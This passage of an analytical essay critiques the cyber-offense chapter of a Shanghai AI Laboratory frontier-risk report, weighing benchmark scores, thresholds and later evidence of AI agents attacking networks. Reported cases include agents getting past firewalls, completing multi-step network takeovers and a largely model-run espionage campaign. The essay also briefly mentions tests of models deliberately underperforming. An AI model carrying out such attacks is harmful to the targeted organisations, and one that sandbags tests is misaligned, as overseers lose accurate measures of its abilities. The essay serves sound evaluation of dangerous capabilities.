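The table seems somewhat more credible than the text, because much of the discussion repeats the July 2025 report almost word for word. The discussion still compares short and detailed prompts, which the new description of the experiment doesn't mention, and refers to a single full-chain environment although there are now five. It also calls Seed-OSS-36B the worst performer, although Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 both scored lower. The repeated text may still be true, and only the records of the runs could show whether any model got past a WAF.

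The claim about reasoning also reappears, with better support. All four models that the laboratory classifies as reasoning models scored higher than the six it classifies as standard. However, the margin between Doubao and GLM-4.7 is only 0.004. The comparison is also between different companies' models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences could explain the pattern.

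Version 1.5 summarizes the CTF experiment but has no new CyBench scores, so it doesn't update the evidence on uplift risk. It adds a defense experiment in which one agent attacks a system and reports what it found, and another repairs the code. A repair counts as successful only if the attack then fails and the service still works. Liu, Yu and colleagues credit this exchange between the agents with improving the rate of successful repairs.

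The summary table in version 1.5 doesn't have the risk-zone column that was in the July 2025 report's table, and the discussion of the new PACEbench scores doesn't place any model in a zone.

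## How the scores became a green-zone placement, and how outsiders responded

Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed two yellow lines for cyber offense: a safety score of 0.6 on CyBench and 0.5 on PACEbench. A model crosses the CyBench line by solving at least 17 of the 40 challenges and the PACEbench line by earning more than 50 of the 100 points.

### How close the models came

DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the line on CyBench, with a safety score of 0.75. It solved 10 challenges and would have needed to solve seven more to cross it. That margin is fairly wide, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's true success rate extends to about 40 percent, where the line is set.

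Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer in the simulated attacks. Its safety score was 0.583, 8.3 points short of the line. PACEbench gives points only for whole tasks, so the gap is easier to understand as a number of tasks. The table assumes that Claude exploited six of the nine single CVEs, as the scoring formula implies.

| Result | Score | Safety score | Crosses the yellow line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as tested | 41.7 | 0.583 | No |
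| The same, plus the three single CVEs it missed | 51.7 | 0.483 | Yes |
| The same, plus the properly configured WAF | 56.7 | 0.433 | Yes |
| Every task except the attack chain | 80.0 | 0.200 | Yes |
| All nine single CVEs and the attack chain, nothing else | 50.0 | 0.500 | No |

Claude would have crossed the threshold if it had gotten past the stronger firewall. The three missing CVEs would also have been enough, even if it had defeated no further defenses.

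Under the laboratory's scheme, a model with the result in the last row would still be in the green zone, even though it had carried an attack from the first break-in to the inner network, which is close to the definition of autonomy risk. The laboratory's most reassuring finding is that no model completed the chain, but completing the chain doesn't determine whether a model crosses the line. A separate rule that any completed chain triggers a warning would fix this problem.

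The margin is also small compared with the difference a better agent can make. A gain of just over 20 percent would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 50 points. PACEagent later raised the same model's score by 65 percent on the enlarged benchmark, although that gain might not have carried over to the July tasks.

### Where the lines came from

The laboratory writes that it proposed the thresholds "based on our empirical evaluation results", and it then judged those same results against the thresholds. Under its own framework, a yellow line should come from a threat scenario. For uplift risk, that would mean explaining what an attacker could do with an agent that solves 17 challenges but not with one that solves 10. The cyber chapter doesn't explain this, or why the two lines differ.

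Setting the lines at other plausible values would have changed the finding that no model crossed them. With a line of 0.6 on both benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have crossed in the simulated attacks. With a line of 0.8 on CyBench, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini would all have crossed. The laboratory may have had good reasons for its choices, but without knowing those reasons, the finding adds little to the scores.

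There is a reasonable case for publishing provisional thresholds anyway. The laboratory calls its thresholds a preliminary reference and asks for a more comprehensive analysis. A first threshold has to be set with limited evidence, and early results at least show what range of scores a benchmark produces. Others face the same difficulty. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk as inherently difficult to set. Vulnerabilities appear and get patched, today's advanced capability may become tomorrow's routine defensive practice, and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

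The lines are also more useful for later models than for the ones in the July report, because anyone could test a new model against the published numbers without the circularity.

### A firm summary and a cautious chapter

According to the report's abstract, "no evaluated models cross the yellow line for cyber offense". The cyber chapter reports the same result but adds that the laboratory cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines. The abstract omits this caveat. The result and the caveat can both be true, because the more powerful models that the laboratory left out might have crossed, and a tested model might do better with another agent or a human partner than its score suggests.

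The abstract includes such a caveat for biological and chemical risks, and it should have given cyber offense the same one.

The chapter's advice is also stricter than a green-zone placement would suggest. As a precaution, the laboratory recommends that developers strengthen mitigations for models "approaching or exceeding" the threshold, a step the framework prescribes for the yellow zone. The laboratory doesn't define "approaching", but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it classified as green, is an obvious candidate, with a score of 0.583 against a line of 0.5.

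The report's summary table rates most experiments on a six-dot scale. Both cyber experiments have two dots, uncontrolled AI research and development has one, and persuasion has three. Since the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, two dots probably mean the upper part of the green zone. The cyber chapter has no rule for converting safety scores into dots, so the ratings add no independent evidence.

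The laboratory also left some kinds of cyber offense untested, including advanced social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and malware generation, because of limited time and resources. The first omission is particularly awkward given the report's own results on persuasion, since a model that can't get past a firewall might still write a message that persuades an employee to hand over a password.

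The green zone's condition of continued monitoring is also hard to meet for open models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, notes that people can copy an open model, remove its safeguards and run it on private systems where it can't be monitored. If a better test later showed that an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 had crossed the yellow line, its developer couldn't recall the copies.

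### Reception

Independent comment on the cyber findings appears scarce. The most detailed outside account came six days after publication from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In issue 422 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2025) summarized both cyber experiments and highlighted that no model completed the attack chain. He didn't mention the yellow lines or the green-zone placement. For the CTF experiment, he listed the four tests of security and IT knowledge but not CyBench, so he didn't report how many challenges the models solved.

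Clark thought the report's experiments on dishonesty and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) were not well constructed, and he declined to discuss their results. He raised no objection to the cyber experiments, but his newsletter only summarized them in a few sentences and did not give them a technical review.

Clark was most struck by the almost one-to-one overlap he saw between the report's risks and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google study in their own models. He found it encouraging that researchers in China and the West agreed on what to worry about. Some of the overlap exists because the laboratory took its distinction between uplift and autonomy from Google. Agreement about which risks to test also doesn't show that the scores or thresholds are right. Clark had no part in the report, but he had a stake in it because his company made two of the tested models.

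Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, later launched a platform that monitors models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest level of its cyber risk index had risen 31 percent in a year. This follow-on work is not an outside check of the July results.

The laboratory's safety score does not separate models that refuse a task from models that can't do it. Concordia AI's platform does address this problem. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, it plots capability and safety separately, and by then it covered 47 models. Concordia AI found consistently low risk in the GPT and Claude families, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were among the least safe models on the laboratory's measure. Both findings can be true if these models are good at hacking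 but have strong safeguards.

A publication page for Bowen Zhou, the report's scientific director, makes the stronger claim that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work. The claim remains unconfirmed because the page names none of these institutions. It also doesn't specify whether they adopted the framework, the tests or the thresholds.

### Newer models on CyBench

Later models soon reached the uplift line. In Concordia AI's first monitoring report, the top CyBench score had risen from 25 to 40 percent in a year. A score of 40 percent gives a safety score of exactly 0.6, which is on the line, and a model that solved one more challenge would cross it.

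TakeoverBench, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55 percent, for a safety score of 0.45. Concordia AI's first report also covered that model. If Concordia AI ran it on CyBench, the model scored no more than 40 percent, so it would have crossed the line in one test but not the other. The laboratory's recommendation specifies a score but not an agent, a step limit or a number of attempts, and those choices can evidently determine which zone a model is placed in.

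By 2026, the line was no longer useful for the strongest models. Meserole (2026), in testimony published by the Frontier Model Forum, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every CyBench task. Mythos's safety score would be zero, and the benchmark can't measure any ability beyond that level.

These results don't show that the July models had crossed the line, because they came from newer models, and one would expect a rising trend if the older models really were weaker. Anthropic's earlier test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself is better evidence against the July placement, though it could put the model on either side of the line.

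### Longer attacks and real incidents

The finding that no model could complete a multi-stage attack held up somewhat longer. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026. The review broadly supports the laboratory's finding but did not repeat its experiment. Its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.

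Two months later, a model completed a much longer attack than the one in PACEbench. An agent must complete 32 steps to take over UK AISI's cyber range, a simulated corporate network for practicing attacks. Global Intelligence's *Frontier AI Models Achieve Dangerous Cyber-Offense Capabilities at Accelerating Pace* (2026), a short item from a news aggregator, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in three of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon after. Meserole also reports that a version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex UK AISI range.

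A model that succeeds three times in ten is unreliable, but it would probably pass on PACEbench, because at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 83 percent of the time.

For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the 32-step range and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power that the models used while working, so each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. Most of the laboratory's July models came out in the same period, so the result suggests that some of them would have got further with a larger budget, particularly in the CTF runs, which stopped after 15 rounds. It can't show how much further, or whether any would have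 crossed a yellow line.

How predictable the later progress was is a matter of dispute. Meserole argues that the newest models' improvement follows long-term trends and isn't a sudden jump. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a different account. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though UK AISI isn't sure that this marks a new, faster one. Even the older estimates imply rapid change over the nine months from July 2025 to April 2026:

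2^(9/8) ≈ 2.2 and 2^(9/4.7) ≈ 3.8

So task length would have roughly doubled on the slower trend and almost quadrupled on the faster one. Either way, a developer couldn't safely rely on a July 2025 placement for a model released the following spring.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to connect to the tests. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* describes a case from the international review in which an AI system worked semi-autonomously and people stepped in only at critical decision points. This is probably the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers went beyond asking a model for advice and had it do much of the work, but they still directed the attack, so the case falls between the laboratory's two categories. Even if they used one of the July models, their success wouldn't contradict the finding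 that no model completed the chain alone. It would be a stronger challenge to the uplift result, because the laboratory never tested a person and a model together.

Anthropic has also published a broader analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), of the techniques behind 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concludes that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The laboratory ran its tests during this period, so misuse of models from that generation was not just hypothetical. But the sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, and it can't show what they would have managed without AI.
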